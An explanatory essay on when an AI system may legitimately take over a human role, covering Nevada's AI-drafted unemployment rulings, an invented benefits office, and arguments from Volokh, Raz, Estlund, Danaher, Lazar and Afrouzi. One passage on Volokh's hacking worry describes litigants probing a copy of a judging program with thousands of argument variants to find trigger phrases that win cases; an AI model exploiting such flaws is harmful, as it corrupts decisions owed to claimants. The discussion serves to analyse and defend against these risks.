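# When an AI system may legitimately take over a human role

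## What it means for an AI system to take over a role

Some positions in courts, hospitals, banks and government offices give the people who hold them power over others. A judge can send someone to prison, a doctor can prescribe or withhold a drug, and a benefits officer can stop a payment. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, software that has learned from data how to classify, predict or write, can now do much of the work of these positions, and some institutions have begun to let them. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what would entitle a system to take over the position itself, partly because they use the same words in different senses. A system may only have to do the job as well as the person did, or it may also need something beyond good performance, such as permission from the people whose cases it will decide.

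### Tasks and roles

A task is a piece of work, such as reading a scan or applying an earnings rule to a stack of payslips, whereas a role is a position with recognised powers and duties towards other people. Adams (2022), in *The Concept of Legitimacy*, describes a role as a bundle of rights, duties, permissions and powers, together with ideals and looser expectations about its holder's behaviour. The contents of the bundle depend on the role's purpose. Professors, for example, have duties to teach that match their students' duties to learn, because a university needs both. Much of the bundle is unwritten. A professor whom nobody could hear would be failing at the role, even though no faculty handbook needs to specify how loudly to lecture.

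People who take up a role also take on obligations that they did not negotiate. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Hardimon, who holds that these obligations attach to the position and bind whoever occupies it. For example, anyone who becomes a doctor takes on a duty of confidentiality.

A system could perform every task in a role and still not hold the role. A gifted law student might draft a better judgment than the judge, but the student's draft has no legal force. Software may find a tumour first, but a licensed doctor must still sign the diagnosis before treatment can begin. Anyone with the tables can work out a pension, but only the civil servant's award commits the state to paying it. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses the term "institutional authority" for work in which a human must own the decision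 even if AI did all the analysis. Sometimes the law requires a human, as with a judge's ruling or an engineer's stamp on structural plans. Sometimes only the audience expects one, as with a teacher leading a class discussion or a member of the clergy at a ceremony. (The paper puts an elected official's vote in this second group, which seems wrong, since legislatures generally have firm rules about who may vote.) These examples show what law and custom require now, which leaves open whether they should require it.

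### Assistance, delegation and succession

An AI system assists a judge when it summarises the case law and the judge makes the decision. Delegation goes further. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) describes it as an arrangement in which one party authorises another to act on its behalf, within limits and under supervision, and keeps the power to suspend or revoke the arrangement. A judge who lets a system grant routine adjournments, but checks the list every Friday and can switch the system off, has delegated. In succession, the system takes over the role's decisions. If a court sends bail applications to a system and no judge decides them, the system has succeeded to that part of the judge's role, even if judges still conduct trials. Delegation can turn into succession if people stop supervising the system.

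Job titles and rules of procedure are a poor guide to whether an AI system is assisting with a role or has taken it over. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI at work, examined the part these systems played in decisions. In health care they assisted, and professionals routinely judged and overrode their output. In finance, automated underwriting systems approved or denied applications, and staff passed the decisions on to customers. In management, people could in principle depart from the system's recommendation, but their institutions expected them to follow it and required them to justify doing anything else. The management case suggests a practical test: if workers need a reason to disagree with the system but none to agree, most of the decision has already moved to the system. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems in general can function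 as the decision-makers by structuring people's choices, even while humans formally keep the last word.

Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals is close to the line between assisting with a role and taking it over. In March 2026 the state's employment agency was weeks away from using a Google-run tool on these appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A state referee still hears both sides. The tool then reviews the documents and the law and writes a ruling, which the referee must sign. Officials said that the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours for a person, and that human review would add ten to thirty minutes. The agency's director calls it a tool that always needs human review. State senator Skip Daly expects that review to become less careful over time,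 because "you get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

This is formally assistance, but whether the tool has taken over the ruling depends on how the referees use their ten to thirty minutes. They are still deciding if they go back to the evidence and rewrite drafts they disagree with, but the tool has taken over if they sign whatever they receive. The share of drafts that referees change would help distinguish these cases, though not conclusively, because good drafts need few changes.

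### An invented benefits office

Real cases combine several problems. The tool may be inaccurate, the contract secret, and the staff overworked. An invented case lets us set the facts and examine one problem at a time.

Suppose that a benefits office hears 10,000 appeals a year. It employs 20 officers, so each decides about 500, and their decisions are wrong in 8% of cases. A proposed AI system is wrong in 5%. It writes clear reasons for every decision, and in blind comparison, where reviewers see decisions without knowing who or what produced them, nobody can tell its work from an officer's. The system therefore has behavioural equivalence with the officers, which means that on a given set of cases its outputs cannot be told apart from theirs, or earn ratings as good. (A gap of three percentage points in error does not show in any single decision, so the system can be both more accurate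 and indistinguishable.)

These figures are assumed. A real office has to estimate its own. Nevada's contract, for instance, required the tool to make decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten.

Replacing the officers with the system reduces the number of people who get a wrong decision from 800 a year to 500, but some of those 500 may be people whose cases an officer would have decided correctly. If the two sets of errors were independent, the system would get right 760 decisions that an officer would have got wrong, and get wrong 460 that an officer would have got right. Those 460 people could accept all the figures above and still ask who had the right to replace the officers.

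What more, if anything, does the system need before it may replace the officers?

### Two senses of legitimacy

Legitimacy has two senses. Power is normatively legitimate if it is morally permissible for someone to hold it over others, whatever people believe about it. The underlying problem, as Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) put it in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, is why some may hold power over others at all in a society of free and equal individuals. A power has descriptive legitimacy to the extent that the people subject to it believe that whoever holds it does so rightfully. This sense goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that every system of authority rests on such a belief.

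Descriptive and normative legitimacy are both useful concepts. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, writes about the descriptive kind, with good reason, since systems that work well can still meet resistance and political backlash if the public does not accept their rule. But it is a mistake to measure one kind and draw a conclusion about the other. A survey showing that most claimants were happy with the benefits system would establish its descriptive legitimacy but leave the normative question open. Stone and Mittelstadt point to Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Those examples concern how the companies behaved more than their right to any power, but they show that public belief can be badly wrong.

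Some theorists resist such a sharp split. The political theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), held that a power relationship is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not merely when they believe in it. Abiri cites Beetham as a source for the descriptive sense of legitimacy, so even specialists classify him differently.

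### May it decide, and does it decide well?

Much of the research on automated decisions is about whether they are fair and accurate. Stone and Mittelstadt think the question of legitimacy, whether someone should have a power, comes before the question of how fairly they exercise it. People who argue over whether the benefits system should be wrong in 5% of cases or 4%, or equally often for men and women, already assume that the system may decide appeals.

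They give the example of a friend who is bad with money. Even if you invest well, care about her and would run her finances better than she does, you aren't entitled to run them. The example only partly fits the benefits office, because a claimant has no right to decide her own appeal in the way your friend has a right to manage her own money. Someone else will decide the appeal, and skill may count for more in choosing between two outsiders.

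Some philosophers reject the separation. Joseph Raz's normal justification thesis holds that one party normally has authority over another if the second will probably do better, by the reasons that already apply to her, by following the first party's directives than by relying on her own judgement. On such a view, deciding well is a large part of what gives someone the right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt name Raz among their opponents and reply that a moral complaint remains even when the results are good. They accept that illegitimate power can sometimes be used permissibly. For example, the apartheid government of South Africa had no right to rule, but it was still better that it enforced the law against murder.

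### Who, how and for what ends

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. He argues that any such power raises three questions: what ends it serves, how its holder exercises it, and who holds it.

The purpose of a benefits office is to pay people what the law grants them, and few would object to that. On the "how" question, Lazar wants power kept to the minimum that its purpose requires, and he wants rules that people can know in advance and that treat like cases alike. Anyone who faces an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and mount a defence, and there must be a working way to challenge decisions and, in the end, to replace those in charge. The "who" question is whether this decision-maker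 has the right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt's version asks why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, sets my bail conditions.

Lazar argues that good answers to the first two questions do not answer the third. His example in *Lecture I* (2024), a lecture on algorithmic government, is the Facebook Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedure impeccable, but he thinks it lacks authority to govern because Facebook decided on its own to create it.

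Lazar reserves "legitimacy" for the "how" question and calls the "who" question one of authority. Most political philosophers, as he acknowledges, use "legitimacy" for the "who" question, and so do Stone and Mittelstadt.

The invented system's low error rate and clear reasons bear on what it achieves and how it works, but the description leaves out who gave it the appeals to decide.

### Authorisation, consent and accountability

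To authorise someone is to give them a power that one is entitled to give, with a stated scope and a way to withdraw it. Lazar holds that authorisation must also be public. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables through a computer system that picks them at random, tells only them, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter and cannot show that anyone appointed him. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the stranger authority and failed.

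Consent is voluntary, informed agreement by the person over whom someone exercises a power. A surgeon needs both a licence from the profession's regulator and the patient's consent, and neither can replace the other. Benefits offices rarely ask for consent. State senator Dina Neal objected that Nevada was signing away citizens' rights without their consent. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, reports that the tool is now in use and claimants cannot opt out. Asking might not help much, because a person who needs the money and has nowhere else to appeal is hardly free to refuse. Stone and Mittelstadt examine this difficulty closely.

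Accountability is the duty to explain and justify decisions, after they are made, to someone who can correct them and impose consequences. Contestability is the claimant's side of accountability, a real chance to challenge a decision and have it changed. An officer who keeps making the same mistake can expect retraining, a reprimand or dismissal, but these measures have little meaning when applied to software. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) concludes that AI systems can never be responsible, and that any office using them must assign all responsibility to people. In the invented office, responsibility might fall to the manager who bought the system, the company that built it or the minister who approved it, but nobody has yet said which.

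### Five answers

One answer to the question about the benefits office is that it is enough for the system to make more correct decisions than the officers do, since correct decisions are what claimants are owed. A second is that claimants and the public must be able to examine the real reasons for its decisions, which may differ from the reasons it gives, however clearly those are written. A third is that someone entitled to hand over the officers' powers, such as a legislature, must actually have done so. A fourth is concerned mainly with what happens after a mistake, and requires identifiable people who will explain the system's decisions, correct them and bear the consequences. The fifth is that some roles must be held by a human being however good the system is, but its defenders must still say whether deciding benefits appeals is one of them.

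## The view that equal performance is enough

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) gives the fullest defence of the view that a system may take over a role once it does the job as well as people do. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argues that courts should in principle accept software as a judge if its written opinions persuade expert readers as often as human judges' opinions do, and if engineers can protect it well enough against hacking. He offered this as a thought experiment and acknowledged that nobody might ever build such software. Tools like the one that drafts Nevada's unemployment rulings have since made the early steps of his argument look less hypothetical, although drafting those rulings is a much smaller job than a chief justice's.

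### Judging the output

Volokh's first principle is to judge a system by its output, not its method. If a program diagnoses illness reliably enough, hospitals should use it, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. The same applies to a program that writes good judicial opinions. But he insists that an AI judge give written reasons. People accept one-line rulings from human judges partly because they trust the judge's character and oath, and software has no equivalent.

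The principle is partly a reply to *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot* (2014), in which Kerr and Mathen asked what would follow if the head of the US Supreme Court turned out to be a machine. They doubted that a machine could follow rules at all, because following rules depends on sharing the human practices that give them meaning. Volokh answers by comparing two imaginary machine judges. Programmers have given Judge Hal the rules of law and instructions for reconciling them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against earlier binding decisions, a process nobody would call following a rule. If expert readers find Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh prefers Robby.

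### The Modified John Henry Test

His second principle is to compare the system with the people who would otherwise do the work. In American legend John Henry hammered holes in rock for a railway, raced a steam drill, won, and died. Volokh points out that the railway could never have hired a whole team of John Henrys, so the drill only had to beat an average crew. His test works like this:

1. Recruit about ten people who perform at the average level for the post.
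2. Give them and the system the same set of tasks, perhaps ten.
3. If nobody can measure the results objectively, ask a panel of about ten experts to mark them without knowing which contestant is the machine.
4. Pass the system if it does at least as well as the average human contestant.

The panel need not be unanimous, though a cautious institution could require a large majority. The human contestants must come from the usual candidates for the role, so a system proposed for the Supreme Court should compete against experienced appeal judges. Volokh also notes, in discussing court interpreters, that the seriousness of mistakes matters as well as their number. Translating "I didn't do it" as "I did it" is worse than producing a clumsy phrase.

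In the invented benefits office, ten officers and the system might each write rulings on the same ten appeals. If the officers' rulings persuade the panel 70% of the time on average, the system passes at 70%, even though perhaps four or five of the officers outscored it. That may sound like a low bar. But the office cannot put its best officer at every desk, and a claimant has no say in which officer she gets. (Ten appeals are far too few for a real test, because a single ruling would move the system's score by ten points.)

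### Persuasion for law, truth for facts

For legal questions, Volokh's third principle uses persuasion as the standard of comparison. He doesn't use correctness because lawyers disagree about what makes a legal answer correct, and a single lawyer may think several answers defensible. An evaluator can still say whether an opinion persuaded her. Volokh means that she must actually agree with the opinion, not just admire it, since most lawyers have at some time praised an argument that didn't convince them. If she agrees, she believes the judge got the law right, so Volokh thinks it makes little sense for her to add that the judge is bad at judging.

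The standard also suggests a design in which the system writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, estimates which opinion is most likely to persuade, and issues that one.

Volokh treats fact-finding separately, because there is a truth about whether a witness lied. He would give the system and several experienced judges recorded testimony and documents from cases where the organisers know what happened, perhaps because conclusive evidence emerged later or because they withheld some evidence from the contestants. Some witnesses should be lying, some honest and some mistaken. The contestants would be scored on how often they find the truth. Volokh concedes that such cases are not typical, since in many disputes nobody ever learns the truth. But if the system matched the judges on the clear cases, he sees no reason to trust it less than them on the unclear ones. One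 possible reason is that people and software may fail on different kinds of case.

This second test matters a good deal for benefits appeals because they often depend on facts, such as whether a claimant resigned or was dismissed, and a persuasive ruling doesn't help the claimant if it is based on the wrong facts.

### From drafting to deciding

The fourth principle is to promote systems in stages. A system might first draft opinions as a judge instructs, and later recommend results. If judges almost never need to change its drafts, and it passes the blind test, Volokh would let it decide. He compares this with a law firm, where partners check an associate's briefs one at a time until they trust her judgement, then promote her and stop checking. Volokh calls this a switch from retail to wholesale evaluation.

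He goes beyond assistance because human judges may favour good-looking litigants, lawyers who are friends, or donors to their election campaigns, and a judge with the last word can bring those preferences back into a decision that the system had kept free of them. Software can have prejudices too, but they are easier to look for. Testers can give it the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race, and make it forget the first version in between, which nobody can do reliably with a judge.

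### Sincerity, mercy, hostility and hacking

Volokh does not promise that an AI judge's stated reasons will be the ones that produced its decision. He thinks human judges are in much the same position, because people often cannot tell why they believed one witness over another, and justify it afterwards. We condemn a judge who secretly rules to please voters, but software presumably has no career to protect. This is a fair point about insincerity, but it is less help to a claimant who needs to know the actual reason so that she can correct a mistake in her file.

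He distinguishes merciful judgments from merciful judges. A machine may be incapable of compassion, but if a panel grades sentencing decisions for compassion and legal soundness without knowing who wrote them, and prefers the machine's, then defendants are receiving the compassionate judgments they wanted.

He concedes more to the objection that the public would be hostile. He says that if people refuse to accept AI judges, that may be reason enough not to have them, even if the refusal is irrational. But he expects attitudes to soften, and cites polls on in vitro fertilisation. In 1969, 26% of Americans polled approved of it and 62% disapproved. By 1978, 60% approved and 28% disapproved. This is weak evidence about AI judges, but it shows that early disapproval of a technology can fade quickly. He also thinks many people already resent the courts for being slow and expensive, and would forgive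 a machine many faults if it were fast and cheap.

Volokh worries most about hacking. Criminals can bribe or threaten human judges, but usually one at a time, whereas one program might decide most of the cases in a state. A hidden flaw could be as bad. An odd phrase in a litigant's statement might reliably win the case, and rich litigants could find it by running thousands of versions of their argument through a copy of the program. Publishing the program would help both watchdogs and cheats find flaws. In his discussion of juries, Volokh suggests having several independently written programs vote, which would make a single flaw less dangerous. He tentatively concludes that the danger does not rule out AI judges, but that anyone proposing them has to deal with it.

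He is also willing to keep some decisions for people. An all-human council could review constitutional disputes over matters such as abortion, leaving the AI chief justice with about 90% of the job.

### Raz's service conception of authority

Volokh calls his approach a form of utilitarianism, meaning he treats oaths, integrity and appointment hearings as means to good judgments. That explains why a court might want the system, but not why the person who loses should treat the ruling as binding.

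The philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority might supply the explanation. It holds that authorities are legitimate when they help people do what those people already have reason to do. Kirby (2017) describes it in *The Service Conception* as the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority. Volokh does not rely on Raz, so combining them produces a further argument that needs its own defense. Cyr (2019) has already applied Raz's theory to government decisions made with AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*.

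Kirby sets out the theory's main conditions. The normal justification thesis requires that people do better by following the authority than by relying on their own judgement. The independence condition requires that, on the matter in question, it be more important for a person to act on the reasons that already apply to her than to decide for herself.

On its own, the normal justification thesis would allow AI systems to hold many roles. An AI doctor would qualify if its dosing instructions left patients healthier than their own guesses would, and an AI tax official would qualify if its assessments were more accurate than taxpayers' own. An AI matchmaker with the power to choose your spouse would also qualify if its choices made for better marriages. The independence condition excludes the matchmaker but not the other two, because Raz thinks that people partly create their own lives through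 choices such as whom to marry. The condition can also divide a role, so that an AI doctor might have authority over the dose while the patient chooses between a longer life and a more comfortable one.

An AI minister is a harder case. On a technical matter, such as the safe level of lead in drinking water, it could meet both conditions. But citizens may have reason to decide the balance between schools and hospitals themselves, together, and a condition about individual choice does not obviously cover that. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers the related objection that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled. On Kirby's reading, Raz gives consent only a small role, which is to make an authority legitimate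 when it falls just short of the other conditions.

Raz's account fits with Volokh's less well than it first appears to, because Volokh compares the machine with the official it would replace, whereas Raz compares following an authority with not following it. Suppose claimants would get their entitlement wrong 20% of the time on their own, 8% of the time if they followed the officers, and 5% if they followed the system. Both the officers and the system could then meet Raz's normal justification thesis, so replacing the officers with the system needs a further argument.

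Raz also holds, in his dependence thesis, that an authority must base its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects. A system that chooses whichever result will most impress a panel might reach the right answers without making any such attempt. Its designers could reply that a good enough system does respond to the claimant's earnings, health and other relevant facts, and that "weighing" need not mean more than this. That may be right, but they would then have to show that the system responds to those facts, and a record of persuasive opinions is not enough to show this.

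In his later work, Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby thinks this requirement is hard to reconcile with other things Raz wrote, and Placani uses it to criticize the whole theory in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If the requirement is correct, a system with an excellent but secret record has no authority. Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* examines the similar claim that experts should rule because they know best. One difficulty is that a reliable expert may be no easier to identify than the right answer. Volokh can help Raz here, since a properly run test with published results would give claimants some evidence of a system's reliability.

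### The cost of keeping the human

Anyone who rejects a more accurate system has to defend the extra mistakes humans would make. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) quotes Volokh telling a Stanford audience that it becomes hard to justify preferring judges "proven to produce a worse work product." Volokh's article also considers people who cannot afford a proper hearing. He thinks even a mediocre AI lawyer would be better than none for many of them, and that cheap AI judges could open the courts to them.

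Suppose the benefits office turns the system down and therefore makes 300 more wrong decisions a year. The office could find out whom this affected by running the system on every appeal without acting on the results, then having an independent reviewer settle the cases in which the system and the officer disagreed. If the officer's errors are independent of the system's and every appeal either succeeds or fails, there would be 1,220 such cases, including 760 that only the system gets right and 460 that only the officer gets right.

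The office would then have a list of 760 people who received a wrong decision because it preferred human officers. Some of them gained, because officers also allow appeals that ought to fail. The rest did not receive money they were legally entitled to. The office could not claim that it had merely failed to help them, because its own staff made the wrong decisions.

The other 460 people would have a complaint if the office switched. But anyone who thinks their complaint outweighs that of the 760 needs to explain why a machine's mistake is worse than the same mistake by an officer. The fact that officers have always done the job doesn't explain this, though something else might.

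This is a strong argument against ignoring the system, but a weaker one for handing the appeals over, because the office could instead send the 1,220 disagreements to a second officer. The system is right in about 62% of them (760 out of 1,220), so the second officer would improve on the system alone by resolving more than 62% correctly, and would make the decisions worse by resolving fewer. Volokh proposes much the same comparison for legal briefs. He would keep testing an AI system's unedited drafts against drafts that a lawyer had edited, and he doubts that clients should keep paying the editor once blind readers find no difference.

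### Does persuading a panel show that a decision is right?

A wrong decision can persuade a panel, and a skilful writer can cause more of these mistakes than a clumsy one. Volokh's design makes the problem worse, because the system issues whichever result it can defend best. For example, a claimant's file might contain a doctor's letter that defeats an otherwise good case for stopping her payments. A ruling against her that omits the letter may persuade a panel that has not seen the file, even though a ruling in her favour might have persuaded it too.

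Volokh reasonably replies that his evaluators are retired judges with decades of practice at resisting advocates, and that any other test of legal correctness would also rest on somebody's judgement. He admits that when an opinion depends on predicting the effects of a new rule, a win may reflect only the evaluators' poor foresight. But we choose human judges by the same imperfect means. The comparison is fair as long as the system is no better than human judges at making a weak case look strong. That could easily change, because the test selects for persuasiveness.

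Volokh's own article contains a better test. At an early stage of the promotion, he has the system write an opinion for each possible outcome, and the judge reads them all before choosing one. A panel that read the rival opinions side by side, with the case file, would be much harder to mislead by omission. Success on that test would be good evidence of legal judgement, though not proof. Where a statute and a payslip determine the answer, the office can check the system's answer against them and use persuasiveness as the test only for questions on which competent lawyers differ.

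### Advisers and bosses

Even if an AI system is nearly always right, that might justify using it only as an adviser. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that someone should rule from the fact that she knows what should be done. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) lays out the argument he attacks: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, people with such knowledge should rule, and so the elite should rule. Estlund disputes the third step.

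In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he said that the argument needs a further principle connecting expertise to authority. He also thought that the claim to expertise must be acceptable to reasonable citizens, some of whom could reasonably doubt that economists know best. But he accepted that someone could be a legitimate boss. *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) says that his question is a real one and sometimes has a satisfactory answer.

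Volokh's comparison with a law firm illustrates the difficulty with this view. An associate's excellent briefs give the partners a reason to promote her, but she becomes a partner only when they do.

Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us." He also suspected that Estlund's appeal to general acceptability came close to a circular defence of democracy. Even if Caplan's reply works against majority rule, it does little to support the benefits system, because the alternative is officers whose claim to decide rests on their appointment.

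The philosopher Jason Brennan, whom Caplan quotes in the blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, argues that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power, so he can accept that expertise does not entitle anyone to it. On this approach, the system needs no right to rule, and the reason to replace the officers is that claimants should not have to put up with bad ones. This would be a powerful argument if the officers were wrong half the time. They are wrong only 8% of the time, which makes them merely second best, and even if they had to go, the office could hire better ones.

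The best reply on Volokh's behalf is that he never claims a system acquires power by passing a test. He says that AI judges would, and should, require special constitutional authorisation, with very broad public support for such a large change. His argument tells the people who can give that authorisation what should count as a good reason for giving it. Read this way, he avoids the expert/boss fallacy but gives up the claim that equal performance is enough by itself, since somebody with the right to promote the system still has to do it.

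### The verdict on the benefits office

Volokh's principles favour replacing the officers, because he would accept a system that performed only as well as they do, and this one performs better. The system's error rate is also better evidence than a panel's approval, because it measures whether decisions were correct. The blind comparison is weaker evidence than it might seem, since reviewers who cannot tell the system's rulings from an officer's may find both unconvincing.

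The office would still need to test the system's fact-finding separately and look for phrases that trigger a win. Volokh suggests replacing AI judges about every three years, after rerunning the test on the latest versions. The office could do the same. Raz's two main conditions are probably also met, because claimants have more reason to want the right answer than to decide their own appeals.

Volokh suggests that his constitutional requirement for promoting a system may not apply to posts that exist only because a legislature created them. A benefits officer's post is probably one of these, so an ordinary statute might be enough. If the office manager simply buys the system and dismisses the officers, she can show claimants an excellent test record, but she can't tell them what gives the system authority over them.

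## The view that decisions must rest on reasons people can examine

An office that relies on an AI system's test record can tell a claimant how often the system is right, but not why she lost her appeal. Some philosophers think this wrongs her even if the decision was correct, because the office is using the state's power over her on grounds she cannot examine.

This view draws on public reason, an idea that the philosopher John Rawls did most to develop. Citizens disagree deeply about religion and morality, so people who hold political power must be able to justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. An officer who stops a payment because the claimant earned more than the law allows has given such a reason, even if the claimant thinks the limit is too low, but an officer who acts on a dream has not. If nobody can state the grounds for a system's decision, people cannot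 tell whether it rests on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept.

### Danaher on rule by algorithm

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for government in which computer algorithms organise the data behind decisions and so limit what people can do. He does not mean that machines seize power, and he thinks such systems can be very useful. His worry is opacity, meaning that people cannot understand why the systems produce the results they do. He argues as follows:

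1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. As governments rely more on algorithms, people can do less of either.
3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise comes from Estlund's argument that a claim to rule on the basis of expertise must be acceptable to reasonable citizens. Danaher applies the same demand to software that governments favour because it gets better results. He thinks treating citizens as moral equals means letting them scrutinise the factors that make the system work, though not every technical detail. Telling taxpayers that a system picks out the people most likely to be evading tax, without saying which factors it uses, would therefore be too little.

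Danaher supports the second premise with three reasons why understandable systems are hard to get. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, and even their programmers often cannot explain a given output. New algorithms also run on top of older ones, so understanding one program may not be enough to explain the result. He compares this with Amazon warehouses where software assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space. The workers understand the system's purpose, but they cannot find a book without the software.

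He does not conclude that governments should give up these systems. He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure, so he would weigh a loss of understanding against greater accuracy and perhaps less bias. He also doubts that human review would solve the problem. Reviewers cannot check a process that nobody understands, and if only experts understand it, citizens will depend on the experts instead.

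The argument is more convincing as a claim about degrees of legitimacy. Chomanski (2022) suggests weakening the first premise to say that a lack of understanding and participation gives us some reason to think a decision less legitimate. This change seems right, since hardly anyone understands how their government sets interest rates or approves drugs, and few people conclude that it has no right to do these things.

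Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to them. If an office ignores a claimant's medical evidence, for example, opacity may hide the wrong without being the wrong itself. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant sense, so critics need a new argument. But the office that uses the software still has duties, and it is hard to see how buying a program could release it from them.

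### Lazar's duties and the publicity argument

In the paper on democratic duties of explanation, Lazar argues that people with power over others have a duty to explain their decisions. He holds that such power must meet standards for how it is used and who holds it, and that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether it does. They can't find out unless the powerful can explain their decisions, including the computer systems behind them. This is why the litter constable in his example, who is appointed in secret, has no authority.

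Lazar thinks this explanation is owed to citizens generally, not only to the person who lost. A claimant may not care how developers trained the benefits system, but legislators and journalists need that information to judge whether the office should use it.

A third argument concerns officials and courts, which apply laws rather than make them. It builds on the political philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that people must be able to see that the state treats them as equals, because everyone makes mistakes about justice and tends to favour their own interests. This publicity argument runs as follows:

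1. Officials and courts have authority because they carry out what a democratic legislature has decided.
2. Citizens can check that they are doing so only if each decision rests on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case, and only if citizens have access to those reasons.
3. A machine-learning system classifies a case by its statistical resemblance to earlier cases, using calculations that people cannot readily follow.
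4. Decisions that such a system determines therefore lack the legitimacy that democratic authority requires.

For example, police who fine a driver because sports cars are often caught speeding have the wrong reason, even if he was speeding. They need a measurement of his speed. The third premise is the weakest, because some systems, such as a program that applies a written earnings rule, do not rely on resemblance. People also make some official judgements without giving reasons, such as when a police officer matches a driver's face to the photograph on a licence, and it would be odd to demand more from a camera doing the same job.

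### Three different demands

People who ask for "an explanation" may want any of three things. Suppose a benefits office stops a claimant's payment because she earned £450 in March and the limit is £400. An explanation of the system would describe its data, its training and the inputs that most affect its output. A reason for the decision would be that her March earnings were over the limit. A justification of the rule would give the reasons for having a limit and the legislature's reasons for setting it at £400.

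An office can meet any one of these demands without meeting the others. Its engineers might understand the system without knowing why the limit is £400. The claimant might know why she lost and still think the rule is indefensible. Danaher mainly asks for an explanation of the system, while the publicity argument requires a reason for each decision.

Knowing which rule was applied may tell a person little about why a decision was made. In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk describes a US State Department policy, announced in March 2025, of using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. The government reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It at first cited a 1952 immigration law and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. The students did not see the evidence against them, and the public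 did not learn how the AI tool contributed to the decisions.

One popular remedy is a counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what difference in her case would have changed the result. The office might tell the claimant that she would have kept her payment if she had received £50 less. This explanation is easy to understand, but it might be true even if the system had wrongly counted a birthday gift as earnings. Pamuk's main objection is that such explanations can increase the state's power over people. If a child-protection system told parents that they could get their child back by moving house, they would have little choice but to move, and no way to question why their address affected the decision.

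Pamuk thinks that publishing the technical details has a different weakness because it mostly empowers AI experts from private companies. Chomanski makes a similar point about information that people could understand only at great expense. He imagines a city council that invites everyone to a public consultation but holds it somewhere residents can reach only by helicopter.

### A judge who only predicts

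The legal scholar Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes the stronger claim, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), that AI judges could not give valid decisions in any desirable legal system, even if we understood exactly how they worked and they wrote exactly what a good human judge would have written.

Afrouzi borrows a Martian from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The Martian knows the position of every particle and the laws of physics, so he can calculate what ink marks a judge will make on a page. Afrouzi adds a "syntax monster", which predicts the same words from statistical patterns in existing texts. In his example, these creatures replace the judges, and one of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can truthfully answer only that, given the arrangement of particles, a human judge's printer would have produced this order. The monster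 can answer only that these words tend to appear with certain other words. Neither answer offers any justification for the order, and Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and walk away.

The printed ruling would contain legal reasons because a human judge's ruling would have contained them, but the monster would not have decided on the basis of those reasons. Afrouzi therefore rejects Volokh's proposal to accept an AI judge that writes persuasive supporting arguments. In many cases the law allows several defensible results, and he thinks one of them is right partly because someone reached it by deciding on the basis of reasons. The monster could replace an economist without this problem, because a market forecast doesn't need a moral or legal basis.

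He sets a low standard for human judges. A judge who mechanically applies a bad rule meets it, because a rule is at least the right kind of thing to justify an order. His argument also doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. He believes that no AI system, present or future, can meet the standard, because every such system works by finding correlations. (John Tasioulas, whom he cites, limits a similar criticism to machine learning.)

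### Does the argument apply to reasoning models?

Many current language models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers first train them to predict text, then reward them for answers that pass a check, such as correct solutions to equations. Afrouzi thinks that when we say an AI system "decides", we mean that it predicts what people will regard as right. This describes training on equations poorly, because a solution is correct whatever people think. It fits law better, because few legal questions have an answer that a computer can check, so developers are more likely to rely on people's ratings.

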